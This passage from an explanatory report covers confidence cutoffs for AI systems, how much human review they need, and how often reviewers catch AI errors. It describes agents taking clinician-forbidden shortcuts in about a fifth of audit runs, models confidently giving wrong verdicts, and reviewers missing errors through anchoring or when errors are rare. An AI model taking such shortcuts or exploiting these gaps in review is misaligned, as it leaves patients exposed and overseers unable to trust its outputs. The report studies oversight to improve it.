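| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.7% | 2.5% | 9 | 5 (55.6%) | 188 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 6.8% | 17 | 12 (70.6%) | 160 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 35.3% | 2.8% | 3 | 2 (66.7%) | 103 | 1 |
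| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 27.7% | 1.2% | 2 | 1 (50.0%) | 81 | 0 |

Four of the five models met the 5% target. But the cutoff accepted only 2.1% to 18.9% of the answers on actual delistings, and 44.4% to 70.6% of those accepted answers were wrong. Across all five models, 28 of the 29 accepted errors were on delistings. The average error rate was low because of hundreds of correct "no" answers.

GPT-5.6 Luna missed the target, with 12 errors in 177 accepted records. Yao and colleagues chose the cutoff without leaving a margin for chance, and a model with a true error rate of 5% would make at least 12 errors in that many records nearly one time in five.

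The delisting error rates are imprecise because each is based on 18 records or fewer. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the 95% interval is about 22% to 69%. The marking was also strict. Gemini recognised 92.8% of the benchmark's 400 delistings but gave the exact date for only 46.0%. Some of the accepted errors may therefore be dates only a few days off, which would matter less to a bank than a missing delisting.

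### The average improves when delistings are rare

A third of the benchmark records are delistings, but a bank's own list would contain far fewer. Suppose 1% of 10,000 listings are delistings, and Gemini 3.6 Flash does as well on each group as it did in the test:

| | Test set | 10,000 listings, 1% delisted |
|---|---|---|
| Delistings accepted | 18 | 19 |
| Of those, wrong | 8 | 8 |
| Other records accepted | 200 | 9,659 |
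| Of those, wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Accepted-error rate, all records | 3.7% | 0.09% |
| Accepted-error rate, delistings | 44% | 44% |
| Review burden | 27.3% | 3.2% |

The system now looks about 40 times more accurate, although its handling of delistings hasn't changed. The review burden also falls, because delistings made up 77 of the 82 records sent to review in the test.

The error rate among the other records is also uncertain. Even with no errors in 200 accepted records, it could be as high as about 1.5%, or roughly 145 wrong records in the larger example.

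### A cutoff for each category

One remedy is to give each category its own cutoff. A bank doesn't know in advance which companies have delisted, so it would need one cutoff for "yes" answers and another for "no" answers.

For "yes" answers, even a perfect score wouldn't save much review work, because too few of them are right. In the full benchmark, Gemini 3.6 Flash said "yes" about 374 times and got all three details right about 145 times. To keep errors at 5%, the bank could accept at most 152 of those answers, so it would have to review at least 59% of them. Even if a date within a week counted as right, the bank would still have to review about half. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) describes the same limit in the diagnosis of rare diseases.

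Separate cutoffs work better when the groups are known beforehand and the model does reasonably well in each. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested this with three small models on school science questions. With an error limit of 10%, they chose cutoffs using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested those cutoffs on a set in which half the questions were hard.

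With a single cutoff, Qwen3-4B exceeded the limit in 47% of trials and Llama-3.1-8B in 32%. Neither exceeded it in any trial when each difficulty level had its own cutoff, but a third model, Gemma-3-4B, still did in 11% because its scores ranked answers poorly. Salem and colleagues had sorted the questions by difficulty using the same scores they were testing, which could have exaggerated the problem. When they used another model's scores to sort the questions, a single cutoff still failed in 31% to 39% of trials, compared with 2% to 7% for separate cutoffs.

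A stronger guarantee, that every group meets the limit at once, would have required much more human review. If people had reviewed every question the models didn't answer, the review burden would have risen from 15% to 52% for Qwen and from 31% to 53% for Llama. The models' accepted-error rates fell to about 2%, far below the 10% limit, so much of that extra review would have been unnecessary.

Each group also needs its own labelled cases. When Salem and colleagues set a new cutoff for Llama on the science questions, they could accept none of its answers with 25 labelled answers, 28% with 50, 56% with 100, and 70% with 500.

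The amount of checking therefore depends largely on the number of groups. TikTok splits its rules on sexually suggestive content into 17 kinds. The table shows the fewest accepted cases an organisation would have to check to show that every group has an error rate below 5%, assuming it finds no errors. The calculation allows a 5% risk of a wrong conclusion, divided equally among the groups.

| Number of groups | Checks per group | Total checks |
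|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 59 |
| 4 | 86 | 344 |
| 17 | 114 | 1,938 |

If TikTok drew the videos at random, it would need many more than 1,938 to get 114 of the rarest kind.

### Reviewing every predicted positive

Another remedy is to have a person check every "yes", whatever its score, as Yao and colleagues recommend for delistings. This adds little work when the event is rare. In the 10,000-listing example, it would add 11 to 19 reviews to the existing 322.

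The case for human review is strongest where false alarms outnumber real events. Dobi and colleagues give the example of a policy that 0.1% of content violates and a model that wrongly flags 0.1% of clean content. Suppose the model also finds 90% of violations. In a million items, it would flag 900 violations and 999 clean items, so more than half its flags would be wrong. Reviewers could correct these errors by checking only the flagged items, which number about 1,900, or 0.2% of the total.

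But nobody would see the 100 violations that the model called clean. Such misses may be the main problem in DelistBench as well. Gemini missed 7.2% of the delistings, which would be about 7 of the 95 in the test, and the cutoff accepted 8 wrong delisting records. Yao and colleagues don't say how many of those 8 were misses. A confident "no" gets the same risk score whether it is right or wrong, so most of the 8 could have been misses. If so, reviewing every "yes" would correct few of the errors, and the bank would overlook the missing records it set up the audit to find.

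Finding the misses takes far more work. In the example, about 7 of some 9,900 "no" answers would be missed delistings, so a random check would find about one for every 1,400 records. The bank could instead test the model on delistings it already knows about, which would take much less work, but these may be easier to find than the ones missing from its database.

### Error limits for each group

An organisation can also use a single cutoff only if no important group does too badly under it. Yao and colleagues propose three limits the cutoff must meet together: a review burden of at most 5%, a minimum share of actual delistings found, and a maximum accepted-error rate. The second limit prevents a bank from shortening its queue by overlooking delistings. If the bank required the model to find 95% of them unaided, all five models would fail.

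Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, offer a way to set limits for two groups at once. Like TikTok, they use an upper and a lower cutoff and leave the cases between them undecided. But where TikTok used a single F1 for all videos, they limit the error rate separately for each true class:

$$R_i = P(\text{wrong decision} \mid \text{true class } i,\ \text{a decision was made})$$

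For a content moderator, one limit would apply to the error rate on actual violations and the other to the error rate on clean videos. The method tests pairs of cutoffs on labelled cases and keeps both error rates within their limits with a chosen probability. This leaves more cases undecided, and a person would have to handle them.

These limits still hold if violations become more or less common, provided that the videos within each class stay similar. A limit on the ordinary accepted-error rate may not, as the delisting example shows. Because the limits don't depend on how common violations are, an organisation can set the cutoffs using equal numbers of violations and clean videos, which takes much less labelling than a random sample when violations are rare. But the method only covers yes-or-no decisions, so a bank could use it for a delisting's status but not for its date.

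A group can also span several of the categories an organisation has planned for. Chen and colleagues broke down their agent's results on sexually suggestive content by the language of each video's text. Among the five largest language groups, F1 ranged from 72.4% to 79.1%. In the weakest group, the agent wrongly flagged 13.2% of clean videos, compared with 8.6% overall. The test set had only 778 clean videos across all languages. If 150 of them were in the weakest group, the 95% interval would run from about 8% to 20%, so the difference could be due to chance. Confirming a difference of this size would take about 260 clean videos in that language.

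TikTok samples accepted model labels for routine checks at the same rate as human labels, so the smallest language groups get the fewest checks, possibly too few. Chen and colleagues say they need a broader audit of these groups before they let the model label a larger share of videos alone.

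## Clinical record audits: how much review 16 AI systems need

The number of errors that remain after a cutoff is set also depends on what reviewers do with the cases they receive. READY, Scale AI's framework for testing AI agents, captures the effects of both the cutoff and the review in one measure, the share of all cases that end up correct. Chatrath and colleagues call this share reliability and calculate how much human review an agent needs to reach a chosen level.

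In September 2026, Scale AI reported results for 16 AI systems that audited hospital records. The systems worked on old, anonymised records from one medical centre, and no hospital acted on their verdicts. Scale AI sells AI services, so it has a commercial interest in how companies choose and test agents.

### The kidney-injury question

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) worked with clinicians to write 25 audit questions for *CliniCARE-Bench* and applied each to 30 patients, for a total of 750 cases. One question is whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours after a CT scan. The evidence is the patient's blood level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail.

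The agent searches the record for the time of the scan, the patient's normal creatinine level and any later tests. The normal level is the lowest value from 3 to 12 months before admission or, if there is none, the value at admission. The agent then gives one of four verdicts:

- Yes, if any level in the 48 hours is at least 0.3 mg/dL above normal or at least 1.5 times normal.
- No, if the record has at least two tests from those 48 hours and neither rule is met.
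- Lack of data, for example if nobody tested creatinine after the scan.
- Medically ambiguous, if the evidence is there but doesn't settle the question. A patient on long-term dialysis is an example, because the machine affects the creatinine level.

If a patient's normal level was 0.9 and the tests after the scan showed 1.0 and 1.3, the answer is yes, because 1.3 is 0.4 above normal.

The agent also states its confidence as a percentage, and whether a clinician reviews the case depends only on that number. With a cutoff of 90%, a verdict of "lack of data" at 95% confidence skips review, since it may well be the right answer. Eight of the 12,000 runs produced no confidence score, and the researchers counted the missing scores as zero so that those runs would go to review first.

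### Choosing a cutoff and testing it

Chatrath and colleagues randomly split the cases into two halves of 375. They used one half to choose each system's cutoff and the other to test it. A verdict counted as correct if it matched a reference verdict, which was usually the majority vote of three AI models.

The reliability formula from the first section can also use the accepted-error rate *r*. With *c* for coverage and *a* for the review success rate, it is

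$$R = c(1 - r) + (1 - c)a$$

Suppose an agent's cutoff accepts 60% of cases without review and 20% of those are wrong. If 90% of reviewed cases end up correct, reliability is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.84. If only 80% do, it is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.80. The ten-point drop in review success lowers reliability by four points because 40% of cases go to review.

For each reliability target, the researchers looked for the cutoff that required the least review while keeping estimated reliability on the first half at least five points above the target (at least 81% for a target of 76%). They then applied that cutoff unchanged to the second half. A system qualified for the 76% target if the 95% lower limit on its reliability there was at least 76%. They assumed throughout that 90% of reviews would succeed.

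Across 31 targets and 16 systems, 95% of the chosen cutoffs qualified with the five-point margin, compared with 46% without it. As in the Egen study, cutoffs tended to do worse on new cases. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI in regulated firms, found that calculating the review burden with hindsight understated it by a factor of about 2.7.

The 76% target is modest, since three of the systems were already right 75.7% of the time on the first half without review.

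### Two systems with nearly the same accuracy

The main finding is that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were about equally accurate without review but needed different amounts of it to qualify at 76%. On the first half of the cases, they were right 72.8% and 72.5% of the time without review. To qualify, GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 29.6%. The table shows the results for the second half, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

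| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone, first half | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Accuracy alone, second half | 69% | 75% |
| Sent to review | 147 of 375 | 111 of 375 |
| Of those, wrong before review | 65 | 50 |
| Accepted | 228 | 264 |
| Of those, wrong | 50 (22%) | 43 (16%) |
| Reliability if review success is 90% | 83% | 86% |

Sonnet's cutoff sent 50 of its 93 wrong verdicts to review, compared with about 28 for a random selection of the same size. GPT-5.4's sent 65 of 115, compared with about 45 at random. Chatrath and colleagues therefore attribute the difference in review burden to how well each system's confidence ranks its answers. On the first half, the ROC-AUC was 0.681 for Sonnet and 0.601 for GPT-5.4.

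The comparison has two weaknesses. Each ROC-AUC has a margin of error of about 0.06, so some of the gap could be due to chance. Also, the two systems were equally accurate on the first half, but Sonnet was about six points more accurate on the second. This didn't affect the cutoffs, which the researchers had already fixed, but it helps explain why Sonnet reached higher reliability with less review.

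Even with the better system, about one in six verdicts that no clinician reviewed was wrong. Reliability can meet a target while the error rate among accepted cases stays high, because the formula averages accepted cases with reviewed ones.

### How well confidence separated right from wrong

Across all 16 systems, ROC-AUC ranged from 0.563 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.711 for Qwen 3.7 Plus. ROC-AUC was almost unrelated to accuracy (correlation −0.12). Qwen, for example, had one of the lowest accuracies, at 66.4%.

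None of these scores is strong. In the half of cases where each system was most confident, 74.5% to 83.7% of verdicts were right. No cutoff brought any system's accepted-error rate down to 10%. A hospital that set a 5% limit, as Snowflake did for its complaints, would have had to review every case.

One case from the benchmark shows how a confidence cutoff can fail. A patient with liver disease was admitted with confusion and fluid in the abdomen. Nobody had sampled the fluid, so the record could neither confirm nor rule out an infection there, and the reference verdict was "lack of data". Thirteen of the 16 systems answered yes or no, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%. The three that gave the right verdict stated 0%, 50% and 95%. A cutoff of 75% would have accepted all 13 wrong verdicts and sent two of the three right ones to a clinician.

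Stated confidence also missed large differences between the four verdicts. These figures combine all 16 systems on the second half of the cases:

| Verdict given | Share correct | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 85.6% | 89.4% |
| No | 65.7% | 89.1% |
| Lack of data | 54.4% | 83.9% |
| Medically ambiguous | 33.6% | 79.7% |

The systems' "no" answers were more than twice as likely to be wrong as their "yes" answers, but the systems were about equally confident in both. A single cutoff caused the same problem for company delistings.

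Chatrath and colleagues added a rule trigger that sent every "lack of data" and "medically ambiguous" verdict to review, whatever its confidence. They expected this to waste clinicians' time, but the average review burden fell slightly, from 53.0% to 48.9%. They still prefer to use confidence alone because the rule works only while those two verdicts are unreliable, which is a reason to keep checking the rule on labelled cases. They acknowledge that using both sources of information would do better than using either alone.

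Accuracy varied even more across the 25 questions than across the verdicts. It averaged 91.7% on whether end-of-life care matched the patient's documented goals, and 37.1% on a question about scoring the severity of pneumonia. Thirty cases per question are too few to show which questions an agent could handle at a given reliability.

Repeating the audit might not have given a better score. In the benchmark paper, Chatrath and colleagues had five systems audit 148 cases three times each. All three verdicts agreed on 69% to 80% of cases, depending on the system, but 18% to 30% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. This smaller set contained a larger share of the hard, indeterminate cases, so the error rates aren't directly comparable with those in the main test.

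### Few confidence values, few cutoffs

Fifteen of the 16 systems qualified at 76%, but one did so only by sending every case to a clinician. The table shows some of the results, and its last column gives the lowest review success rate at which the chosen cutoff would still have qualified.

| System | Review burden | Reliability | 95% lower limit | Lowest review success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
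| GPT-5.5 | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | 66.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.4% | 83.9% | 80.7% | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 33.9% | 80.9% | 77.7% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 61.9% | 87.4% | 85.1% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | none |

Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five distinct confidence values, while GPT-5.4-mini used 36. Five values allow only four ways to divide the cases into an accepted group and a reviewed group, and these cutoffs can be far apart. Gemini gave its highest value to about two-thirds of the cases in the second half, so the strictest cutoff that still accepted any cases sent 33.6% to review. The only way to review more was to review all of them.

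On the first half, the cutoff that sent about a third of cases to review fell short of the required 81%, so the procedure selected full review. On the second half, the same cutoff would have reached 83.8%, with a lower limit of 80.8%, and would have qualified. With more confidence values, the researchers could have chosen a slightly stricter cutoff instead of reviewing all of the agent's cases.

Qwen had a milder form of this problem. It was as accurate as MiniMax on the first half, and its confidence ranked its answers better, yet it needed almost twice as much review. Its available cutoffs jumped from 31.5% review to 61.9%, and the lower one wasn't enough to meet the target. The higher one gave 87.4% reliability, 11 points above the target. A buyer comparing the two systems only at this target would pick MiniMax because it needs less review, but that advantage might disappear at another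 target.

GLM-5.2 failed for a different reason. It was right 75.7% of the time on the first half, so a cutoff with very little review seemed sufficient, but its accuracy fell to about 71% on the second half. Its estimated reliability there was still just above 76%, but the lower limit was 72.5%. Better reviewers could not have fixed this, because they saw only 41 of the 375 cases, and getting all 41 right would have raised the lower limit only to 73.6%. GLM-5.2 would have needed a margin of at least 7.5 points, which would have raised its review burden to 32.0%.

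### Right verdicts reached the wrong way

The main test counts a verdict as correct regardless of how the agent reached it. Clinicians had also listed forbidden shortcuts for each question, such as ruling out an infection without a fluid test. The agent took at least one of these shortcuts in 21.9% of runs.

When Chatrath and colleagues counted those runs as failures, the average review burden rose from 53.0% to 69.8%. For two smaller Gemini models, it rose from about 38% to 100% at the 76% target. Sonnet needed 41.6% review and GPT-5.4 needed 46.9%, narrowing the gap between them from about ten points to five. The researchers write that neither of the two could be deployed under this stricter definition, but their table shows both qualifying.

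### What the review would cost

The study mostly reports the share of cases reviewed rather than a dollar cost. Scale Labs' *The Cost of Reliable AI*, an online leaderboard from the same company, gives dollar totals that combine the cost of running the model with the cost of the reviews. The published totals for a target of 85% imply $25 per review.

| System | Model cost per case | Review burden | Total per case |
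|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $0.92 | 35.2% | $9.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | $1.51 | 33.2% | $9.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.73 | 57.7% | $15.16 |
| gpt-oss-120b | $0.10 | 91.9% | $23.07 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.95 | 100% | $25.95 |

Review accounts for most of the total cost, so a model that is cheaper to run can cost more overall. GPT-5.4 costs $0.20 less to run than Sonnet, but its extra reviews cost $5.63. GPT-5.5 becomes cheaper overall than Sonnet when a review costs more than about $29, because it needs slightly less review. At $100 an hour, $25 pays for 15 minutes of a clinician's time, which may be too little to check a long hospital record.

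If clinicians did all the audits at $25 each and were right 90% of the time, auditing 100 cases would cost $2,500 and produce 10 errors. With Sonnet, it would cost $972 and produce 15 errors. The hospital would save about $306 for each additional error, so Sonnet would be worth using only if an error cost less than that.

These review burdens are probably too low. In *Introducing READY*, Scale AI's announcement of the framework, Xue, Chatrath and Zhu report that every system needs full review by the time the target reaches about 85%, but the leaderboard lists 35.2% for Sonnet at that target. The safety margin, which the leaderboard doesn't mention, probably explains the difference. With a five-point margin, a target of 85% requires an estimated reliability of 90%. The researchers assumed that reviewers were right 90% of the time, and the accepted verdicts were always less accurate than that,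 so only full review could reach 90%. The need for full review at 85% therefore results from the margin and the assumed reviewer accuracy as well as from the agents.

### The assumed 90% review success rate

No clinician reviewed the cases that the cutoffs flagged for review. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, cites Green's argument that policies requiring human oversight often rely on untested assumptions about reviewers' abilities. Chatrath and colleagues state their assumption and test how much it matters. The table shows the average review burden across all systems and targets, and the burden for two systems at the 76% target.

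| Assumed review success | Average, all systems and targets | Claude Sonnet 5 at 76% | GPT-5.4 at 76% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76.3% | 41.6% | 68.8% |
| 85% | 65.1% | 29.6% | 49.9% |
| 90% | 53.0% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| 95% | 44.6% | 25.6% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 38.9% | 25.6% | 27.2% |

Lowering the assumed rate from 90% to 80% raised the average review burden by 23 points. At the 76% target, nine of the 16 systems would then have sent every case to a clinician. Less effective reviewers have to read more cases to meet a fixed reliability target, whereas a cost-based cutoff would send them fewer.

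As in the insurer's queue, the catch rate can be lower than the success rate. Sonnet was right in 61 of the 111 cases sent to review. To reach a 90% success rate, clinicians would have to correct 39 of the other 50, a catch rate of 78%, without changing any right verdict. For 80%, they would have to correct 28. Sonnet would still have qualified at 76% if they had corrected only 14. GPT-5.4 would have needed better reviewers, able to correct about 36 of its 65 wrong verdicts.

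The benchmark paper contains some evidence on what clinicians might achieve. Three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) voted on the reference verdicts. Clinicians then judged a sample of the cases after reading the three models' reports, without knowing which model wrote each report. Their verdicts matched the reference in 64 of 70 cases (91%), which seems to support the assumption.

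But that sample covered all kinds of cases, while a review queue contains the doubtful ones. The clinicians matched the reference in all 46 cases where the three models had agreed, but in only 18 of the 24 (75%) where the models had split two to one. If the cases in a review queue are more like the split ones, 75% may be a better estimate than 90%. At 75%, only five of the 15 qualifying systems would still have qualified with the same cutoffs.

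A mismatch doesn't prove that the clinician was wrong, though, because the reference may have been the mistake. In each mismatch, the clinician had sided with the outvoted model. The models split on 183 of the 750 cases. If clinicians would reject a quarter of those reference verdicts, about 46 cases have a disputed answer. In a sample of 25 cases, two clinicians agreed on only 80% of verdicts. Some questions may therefore have no verdict reviewers would reliably agree on, and more careful review would not bring the success rate to 90%.

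Chatrath and colleagues recommend that future tests measure review success directly. If clinicians used the full records to review 100 randomly chosen cases from the queue, and the result was 80%, the margin of error would be about eight points either way. Narrowing it to four points would take about 400 reviews, more than the number of cases in the second half of this test.

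## Doctors checking AI-drafted messages: what reviewers catch

Scale AI assumed in its hospital audits that 90% of reviews would succeed. Other researchers have measured the share of errors that reviewers catch, with results ranging from about 40% to about 90%.

Doctors routinely check AI drafts when replying to patients. Software drafts an answer to each message, and a clinician sends, edits or ignores it. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 professionals at a large New York health system, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The software also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that got no reply, which gave staff more to read. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in live pilots nearly always had to edit a draft before sending it.

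These figures don't show how many errors the clinicians caught. A doctor can soften the tone of a draft and leave a wrong dose in it, and an unused draft may have been correct. To measure a catch rate, researchers have to know which outputs are wrong, so they often plant the errors themselves.

### Planted errors in medical advice

In one trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendation for each case, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

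*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given error-free advice picked the right leading diagnosis 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those whose advice contained errors in three of six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with good advice, the second group was right only about 62% of the time on the other three. This suggests that the errors changed more than a quarter of the diagnoses in those three cases, though the 62% isn't a catch rate because some physicians never read the advice.

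The trial's title refers to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. The training didn't prevent this bias, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so we can't tell whether the training helped.

### Hidden defects in AI-written code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) directly measured how often people catch defects in AI-written code. They had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. Participants knew these checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39%.

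In one task, the agent wrote code to add up a customer's charges, but the code ignored refunds. Rerunning the task's example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants did more than run the automatic checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but much of this extra checking was too general to help. They tested something specific to the task in 40 cases, and in 35 of these the result exposed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of those cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed another two defects in other ways.

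The participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

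The catch rate also ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, and from 17% for beginners to 57% for advanced programmers. A single figure such as 39% therefore depends on the mix of errors and reviewers.

### Where review worked well

Emergency doctors did better with hospital discharge notes. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians each used that draft, and all but the least experienced removed the false entry. One error is very little evidence, and a doctor who knows the case can easily spot this kind.

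*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a study by Gertz and colleagues in which radiologists also caught most of the errors planted in 200 reports. Senior radiologists found 89.3%, and attending physicians and residents found 80.0%. The errors included spelling mistakes and left-right mix-ups, which reviewers can often spot from the text alone.

Missing information is probably harder to detect. *For the record* (2026) reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, but warns that reviewers may overlook omissions because they have to recognise what isn't there.

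Other evidence on clinical notes is less encouraging. *One note in three* (2026) cites a vendor's preprint in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. If all the automated findings were real, the clinicians caught errors in at most about a quarter of the faulty notes. But some of those findings could have been false alarms, and the vendor has an interest in the comparison.

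### Seeing the model's answer first

A reviewer who reads a draft before forming an opinion may anchor on it, staying too close to the first answer they see. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 paid online workers, who labelled quotes from community conversations by theme, some with a model's suggestions and some without.

The main test used 200 quotes about health and vaccines, and five people labelled each one. A label counted if at least three of the five chose it.

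| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| GPT-4's labels that the group also chose | 40% | 81–87% |

Suggestions didn't make people faster, although some of the added time may have come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. People with suggestions were more confident in their answers. The themes were open to interpretation, so the experiment shows how far suggestions moved people's answers but not whether the new answers were worse.

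Reviewers' verdicts can overstate a model's accuracy if the reviewers have seen its suggestions. GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.47 against labels from people who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. An insurer that sets its cutoff using dates its handlers approved could overestimate its model's accuracy in the same way. The people who label its audit sample should work without seeing the model's answer.

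A mammogram study that could compare radiologists' ratings with a correct rating shows that anchoring can cause errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists ratings that supposedly came from an AI product. When the suggested rating was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The suggestions were single ratings, not generated text. The review calls it plausible that fluent text has a stronger effect, but found no study that tested this.

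One countermeasure is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the model's. These experiments support the idea only indirectly, because they compared people who saw a suggestion with people who didn't. Reviewers who judged first could still change a correct answer after seeing the model's. The method suits a claims handler, who can read a date from a letter in seconds, better than a doctor, who would no longer need the draft after writing a full reply.

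### When errors are rare

The cutoff also affects what share of the queue contains errors, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average.

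Taking a majority vote of seven students made the miss rate even higher. A vote helps only if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. With an individual miss rate of 51.1% and independent errors, a vote of seven would miss about 52%.

The experiment used images, so applying it to AI drafts is conjecture. If the effect carries over, it is a bigger problem for audits than for the review queue, because about 26% of the dates in the insurer's queue are wrong, compared with 3% of the accepted dates it audits. If auditors missed half of the errors in accepted dates, they would measure an error rate of 1.5% instead of 3%.

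Missing more errors when they are rare can also be a sensible choice. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who wants to minimise the total time lost to checking, repairs and missed errors. The best time to spend checking a draft is

$$V = \kappa \ln\frac{q}{q_0}, \qquad q_0 = \frac{\kappa}{c - R}$$

where *q* is the share of drafts that the reviewer believes are wrong, *κ* is the average time needed to find an error, *R* is the time to repair it and *c* is the time lost if it gets through. If *q* is below *q*₀, checking isn't worth the time. The chance of catching an error is 1 − *e*^(−*V*/*κ*).

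In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and a missed error counts as a loss of 600 minutes. If 10% of drafts are wrong, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each and would catch 92% of the errors. If 2% are wrong, the reviewer should spend 4 minutes on each and would catch 58%. But a reviewer who believes 1% are wrong when 10% are would spend less than a minute on each and catch 15%.

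Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer, not on people. When the reviewer was told an error rate ten times too low, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. When it knew the true rate, it let none through.

The programming experiment suggests that people may also relax after a correct output. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

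### Showing reviewers a score

A visible warning may help reviewers decide where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating averaged scores from three models from different companies or model families. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who did not (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

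The trial tested the benchmark figure and the ratings together, so it can't show which one helped. It also mixed good and bad recommendations, whereas in a queue of only low-scoring outputs, the score would be less useful for deciding which ones need extra care. If all three models missed the same error, the physician would see a green light on a wrong recommendation.

A better display doesn't always make reviewers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the screen people use to check an AI agent's work so that it listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. An organisation that judged the new screen by speed or by reviewers' opinions of it would have overestimated how well it worked.

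### A second reviewer

Two reviewers who each catch half the errors would together catch 75% if their misses were independent and either could correct the output. In practice, both are likely to miss the same difficult errors. Suppose half the errors are as hard to catch as those in the hardest programming task, with a catch rate of 8%, and half are as easy as those in the easiest, at 75%. One reviewer would catch 41.5% on average, and two would catch 55%. Using the average rate for every error would give 66% for two reviewers.

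How reviewers' answers are combined also affects which errors get caught. Under a majority rule, one reviewer who spots a rare error can be outvoted. TikTok's system calls in a second reviewer only when the first disagrees with the model, so the second never sees model errors that the first approves.

A second reader doesn't necessarily defer to an AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision when a wrong first opinion came from AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% versus 85.0%) because the AI wrongly flagged more healthy women.

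### Planted-error tests and workload limits

An organisation can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting known errors in their queue. Even a small test can detect a serious problem. If the organisation plants 20 errors and reviewers must catch at least 14 to pass, a team that catches 80% of errors would pass 91% of the time, while one that catches 50% would pass only 6% of the time. The software must remove the planted errors before anyone uses the outputs.

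Planted errors need to be as hard to find as real ones, and the range from 8% to 75% in the programming experiment shows how misleading an easy set could be. The best source is probably real errors that earlier reviewers missed and someone found later. Planting errors also makes errors more common in the queue, which may raise the catch rate. Adding 20 wrong dates to an audit of 300 dates, 9 of them already wrong, would raise the error rate from 3% to 9%.

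Showing reviewers how well they did may help them catch more errors. Participants in the programming experiment saw their results after three tasks, and their catch rate then rose from 28% to 51%. They targeted their checks better but didn't check more often. The experiment had no group without feedback, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement.

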